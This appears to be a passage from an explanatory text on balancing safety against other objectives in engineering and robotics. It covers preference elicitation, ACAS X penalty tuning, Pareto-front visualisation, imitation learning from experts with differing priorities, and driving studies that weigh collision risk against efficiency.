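In the first question, the safer design prevents two near-collisions but issues 800 more alerts, or 400 for each near-collision prevented. An expert who prefers it must think that a near-collision is at least as bad as 400 alerts, which rules out every lower value. If the engineers add a third measure, such as how often the system reverses its own advice, they must find two exchange rates. The possible pairs of rates then fill an area, and each answer rules out the pairs on one side of a straight line through it.

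One careless answer can permanently rule out the true value. Bayesian methods avoid this by making some values less probable instead of discarding them. Suppose the expert answers wrongly 10% of the time, and every value from 0 to 800 is equally probable at the start. After the same three answers, there is a 72% chance that w is between 500 and 600 and a 4% chance that it is below 400, so later answers can still correct a mistake in the first. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation for Multiobjective Engineering Design Optimization* (Lepird, Owen and Kochenderfer, 2015) takes this approach.

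Both versions assume that the expert has a fixed exchange rate, and the engineers may not be able to tell from the answers when this is false. For example, an expert might accept at most three near-collisions and, within that limit, want as few alerts as possible. This expert would choose the safer design in the first question and the quieter one in the other two. The engineers would conclude that w is between 400 and 500, and all three answers would fit that conclusion, even though no value of w describes what the expert wants. Asking about designs on both sides of a suspected limit would help expose the problem.

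Engineers can also alternate between asking people which outcomes they prefer and running the optimisation. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach when experiments are expensive, so that the answers can direct the search towards outcomes people care about.

### Collision risk and needless alerts in ACAS X

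Large aircraft in American and European airspace must carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, if necessary, tells them to climb or descend. Its rules are decades old, and Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) point out in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that they are difficult to modify. Its planned successor, ACAS X, has to balance the same two aims as the invented example. A developer quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation explained that engineers could build a perfectly safe system that alerted pilots all the time, though such a system would be useless in practice.

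*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that collision avoidance is hard because sensors are noisy and pilots don't all respond in the same way. ACAS X therefore treats it as a POMDP. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software* (Lepird, 2015) lists five state variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the current advice to the pilot, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The system receives a large penalty if the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically when that time runs out. It also receives a small penalty for each piece of advice, and an especially harsh one for a reversal, such as telling the pilot to climb five seconds after saying to descend, because reversals can make pilots lose faith in the system.

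The planner uses an approximation called QMDP. It scores each action in every possible state, then averages the scores using its belief. This is much faster than solving the full POMDP, but it can be suboptimal.

Experts who are asked to set the penalties directly can't tell from a penalty how the system will behave. Lowering the penalty for an alert relative to that for a near-collision will probably reduce near-collisions, but the system may then alert too often. Lepird reports that the relationship between penalties and performance is highly irregular and that only extensive simulation reveals it. So Lepird asked aviation experts around the world to compare designs in pairs, and used their answers to build a function that scores a design's performance. A computer search then looked for penalties that would give a high score.

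ACAS X therefore has two sets of numbers. The experts' answers determine how much each outcome matters, and the search finds penalties that lead the planner to good outcomes. A penalty ten times as large doesn't mean the experts consider the event ten times as bad.

Simulating one design took about 20 minutes on 512 computing nodes, so testing 5,000 designs one after another would take about ten weeks. Lepird instead used a surrogate model, a formula that is quick to compute and is fitted to the results so far, to decide which design to simulate next.

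In tests, Lepird's method of choosing questions approached an expert's true preferences faster than existing methods did. Such a test needs an artificial expert, because nobody knows a real expert's exact weights. Lepird also reports that the method captured the real experts' intentions and led to a design better suited to their needs, which is encouraging but harder to verify.

For traffic alerts, which warn the pilot before any instruction to climb or descend, Lepird computed the Pareto front directly with a genetic algorithm. The front revealed a weakness in the alert logic, and changing that logic improved performance on every measure. Choosing different weights on the old front would not have found this improvement. Earlier simulations of ACAS X as a whole had similarly shown that it was safer than TCAS and gave fewer alerts. In both cases, a better design removed part of the conflict,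 so nobody had to decide how much safety to give up for fewer alerts to get these improvements.

### Reading a computed front

With two objectives, one chart can show the whole front, but showing it gets harder if safety splits into several objectives. Osika and colleagues note that a problem with five objectives can have hundreds of solutions, and even three or four objectives can overwhelm the people choosing. Their example is a plan that sets monthly water releases for four reservoirs in the Nile basin over 20 years. The objectives include avoiding water shortages in Egypt and Sudan and generating electricity in Egypt and Ethiopia.

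One common chart gives each objective its own vertical axis and draws each solution as a line across the axes. The reservoir chart has only four objectives and is already cluttered. Users can instead plot two objectives at a time, but this takes six charts for four objectives and 45 for ten. Software can highlight the best solution for each objective, but these extremes may not be good compromises. It can also search for simple rules that separate the solutions a user likes from the rest.

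Osika and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dy and others (2022) measured how quickly and accurately people made decisions with four kinds of chart. People could consider only a limited number of dimensions at once. Such experiments are rare. Osika and colleagues found few systematic studies of who makes these decisions and what help they need, so designers of decision tools mostly rely on assumptions or anecdotes. Most of the tools are also meant for researchers and engineers, although a city council may make the decision.

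Showing people fewer options helps if the options are well chosen. Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues (2023), in *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems*, choose weights so that nobody loses much by taking the best option on the list. In the warehouse with three robot speeds, for example, an owner who values preventing a death at £10 million would prefer Slow, which has a total cost of £500,000 a year. If the list contains only Medium and Fast, the lowest total cost is £550,000, so the owner loses £50,000 a year. Much like OLSAR, the algorithm keeps adding the best plan for the weights at which this loss could be largest. Evenly spaced weights can instead fill the list with nearly identical robot paths. Because the algorithm relies on weighted sums, it never offers an unsupported plan.

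Near-duplicates can also mislead a system that learns from people's choices. A common model assumes that people choose each option with a probability that depends on its score. Suppose a robot offers one safe path and ten almost identical fast ones, and the user likes both kinds equally. The model predicts that the user will choose the safe path only one time in eleven. If the user chooses it half the time, the robot will greatly overestimate how much the user cares about safety.

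### When experts cannot choose

Most methods that learn from comparisons require the expert to rank each pair of options, or discard the pair when the expert can't. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let the expert say that two options are incomparable, and treat this answer as evidence that the objectives conflict. This drops the completeness condition, that any two options can be compared, which a single reward relies on.

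Suppose the first option is better than the second by δ₁ on one objective and by δ₂ on the other, where a negative number means worse. Their model gives each answer a score:

- the first is better: (δ₁ + δ₂) ÷ 2
- the second is better: −(δ₁ + δ₂) ÷ 2
- they are equally good: a constant α
- they are incomparable: γ × |δ₁ − δ₂| ÷ √2 + β

The probability of an answer is proportional to exp(score). The examples here use α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 1. If one route scores (7, 7) and another (4, 4), the expert prefers the first about 84% of the time and calls them incomparable about 4% of the time. The expert will almost certainly call the ridge at (10, 0) and the valley at (0, 10) incomparable.

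Drago and colleagues study what a designer could learn from unlimited answers to sufficiently varied questions. With two objectives, the designer can learn both, but not which is which or how strongly they conflict, so a person would have to look at the results to see which one is safety. Any policy that is best for some positive weights on the learned objectives is Pareto-optimal for the true ones, but these policies may cover only part of the true front. With three objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same answers, and some of the resulting policies may be only approximately Pareto-optimal. With more than three, the guarantee covers only weights that are close to equal.

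Labelling the objectives is easier if the designer asks about each one separately, for example which trip was safer and which was faster. Drago and colleagues mention several methods that do this, including one from *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Astudillo, Li and colleagues, 2025). With either kind of question, the designer may learn what the options are without learning which to choose. For example, an expert who calls the ridge and the valley incomparable hasn't said how much performance a point of safety is worth.

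### Learning from what experts do

Experts may find it easier to show what they would do than to answer questions, but a single demonstration reveals little about their weights. If a driver takes the ridge, any weight on performance from 0.5 to 1 explains the choice. If the driver takes the middle road at (4, 4), no weight explains it, and a method that assumes a weighted sum has to treat the choice as a mistake. Behaviour also depends on beliefs, so a driver who avoids the ridge may care a lot about safety or may expect more ice than the dispatcher does.

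Developers often use behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the experts directly without estimating their weights. They also commonly pool demonstrations from many people, which can fail badly when those people have different priorities.

Suppose road repairs raise the middle road's score to (8, 8). One expert cares only about performance and always takes the ridge, while another cares only about safety and always takes the valley. A policy trained on equal amounts of data from both learns to take each route half the time and scores (5, 5) on average. Each expert's choice is Pareto-optimal, but both experts would prefer the middle road to this policy, because the middle road scores 3 points higher on both performance and safety. More data would not help, because the robot would only copy the mixture more exactly.

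In *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026) prove that this can happen even with unlimited data. In their worst case, another policy beats the pooled one on every objective by a third of the highest possible total.

The results can be even worse if training averages the experts' action probabilities in each state. Suppose a corridor has a fast exit at one end and a safe exit at the other, and one expert always walks left while the other always walks right. A robot that copies one of them at random at each step, with equal probability, will wander back and forth. If both exits are 10 steps away, it will take 100 steps on average to reach one.

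Training a separate policy for each expert avoids these problems, but needs much more data. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues' method, MA-BC, shares data only where it is safe to do so:

1. Find the states in which the experts took different actions.
2. Pool the data from all other states.
3. Train one policy for each expert, on that expert's own data plus the pooled data.

If the experts disagree in 10 states out of 1,000, each expert's own data mainly has to cover those 10. Sharing data works best when the experts visit the shared states about equally often, and there is no data to share if they never visit the same states. In three small simulated tasks, including Deep Sea Treasure, a policy trained on all the experts' pooled data never reached the Pareto front, however much data it had. Policies trained separately on each expert's data did reach it, and MA-BC reached it with less data. In a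 drone task with continuous states, MA-BC needs a tolerance for how similar two situations must be before it shares data, and it no longer has a guarantee.

MA-BC reproduces the experts' own trade-offs. If one drives fast and the other drives safely, it won't find the compromises between them. Kim, Yoo and Woo (2024), in *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation*, try to fill that gap with a method called ParIRL. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour:

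1. Infer a reward function from each of the two experts' data, and train a policy on each.
2. Look for new reward functions between the two, each close to one of them.
3. Train a policy on each new reward function, and collect data from the new policies.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the newest reward functions, working inwards.
5. Train a single network to imitate all the policies, with the desired trade-off as an input.

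On five simulated tasks with two objectives, ParIRL's hypervolume was on average 9.8% below that of a method that could see the true rewards. The best of the other imitation methods, trained on blends of the two datasets, was 26.9% below. In a driving simulator, ParIRL learned from one driver who stayed in lane at low speed and another who often overtook. It produced a range of styles in between, with up to two lane changes. This lets passengers adjust the driving style between those of the two drivers, but someone still has to choose the setting. The setting has no units, so a passenger can't tell from it how much extra risk a faster style brings.

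### Two driving studies

Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, simulated a car that has to move from the rightmost lane of a four-lane motorway to the leftmost within one kilometre. The car can see the other vehicles but has to estimate from their behaviour how aggressive or polite their drivers are. It earns 1 point for reaching the target lane in time. It loses λ points at each step in which any vehicle brakes hard, and another λ if any vehicle drives below 15 metres per second.

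The weight λ sets how heavily hard braking counts against reaching the lane. If we ignore discounting, a car with λ = 0.5 should accept the certainty of braking hard once if that is the only way to reach the lane. With λ = 8, it should accept at most a one-in-eight risk of doing so. Sunberg and Kochenderfer tried weights of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and ran 5,000 simulations at each, which keeps the standard error of a measured percentage to at most 0.7 points.

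They used the resulting fronts to compare planners. If one planner's front is better at every weight, that planner is better whichever weight is right, so no expert has to choose the weight. Of the two simplest planners, the one that assumed every driver was average often reached the lane but caused many unsafe situations. The other, which treated drivers' behaviour as pure chance, was safer but never succeeded on more than 80% of trips. A full POMDP planner typically halved the rate of unsafe situations compared with these two, or raised the success rate by half. Its advantage over QMDP, the approximation used in ACAS X, was largest when one trait of a driver revealed little about the others. When all the traits varied together, simpler methods that estimated them did almost as well.

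Two of the fronts had a kink at λ = 2, where more weight on safety didn't give the expected improvement. Sunberg and Kochenderfer think this is probably because a more cautious car spends longer on the road, which leaves more time for something to go wrong. Hard braking per kilometre did fall as the weight rose, but the chart counted trips with at least one unsafe event. An expert who raised the weight to get safer trips might therefore not get them.

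The study doesn't include a recommended weight for a real car. Choosing one from these results would be hard because the simulation rules out crashes. An expert would first need to know how often hard braking or slow driving leads to an injury on a real road.

*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) expresses every objective in euros. A simulated lorry earns revenue for completing a trip and incurs costs for collisions, energy and the driver's time. With equal weights, the sum is the profit. Doubling the weight on energy has the same effect as doubling the price of electricity, so operators can enter new prices as weights without retraining the network.

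Prices also let the researchers check their results against a benchmark. They calculated that the cheapest constant speed on an empty road is about 87 kilometres per hour, costing €3.68 for three kilometres. The best learned policies matched this cost per metre, to the nearest hundredth of a cent, at all three traffic levels.

The price of a collision is harder to justify than the price of electricity. HSE's figures for employers suggest that a price covering only the operator's losses leaves out most of the harm to other people. The lorry also has a safety filter that blocks lane changes when gaps between vehicles are too small. Without the filter, fewer of the policies were collision-free.

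Pathare and colleagues tested 500 sets of weights on five trips each and plotted only the policies that had no collisions. They had good reason to exclude the others, because a lorry that crashes early uses little energy and driver time, so its costs look low. But the resulting charts mainly show a trade-off between energy and driver costs, and five trips are far too few to establish that a policy is safe. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten has a 59% chance of completing five without a collision. To be 95% confident that the true crash rate is below one in a thousand trips, an operator would need about 3,000 trips in a row without a crash.
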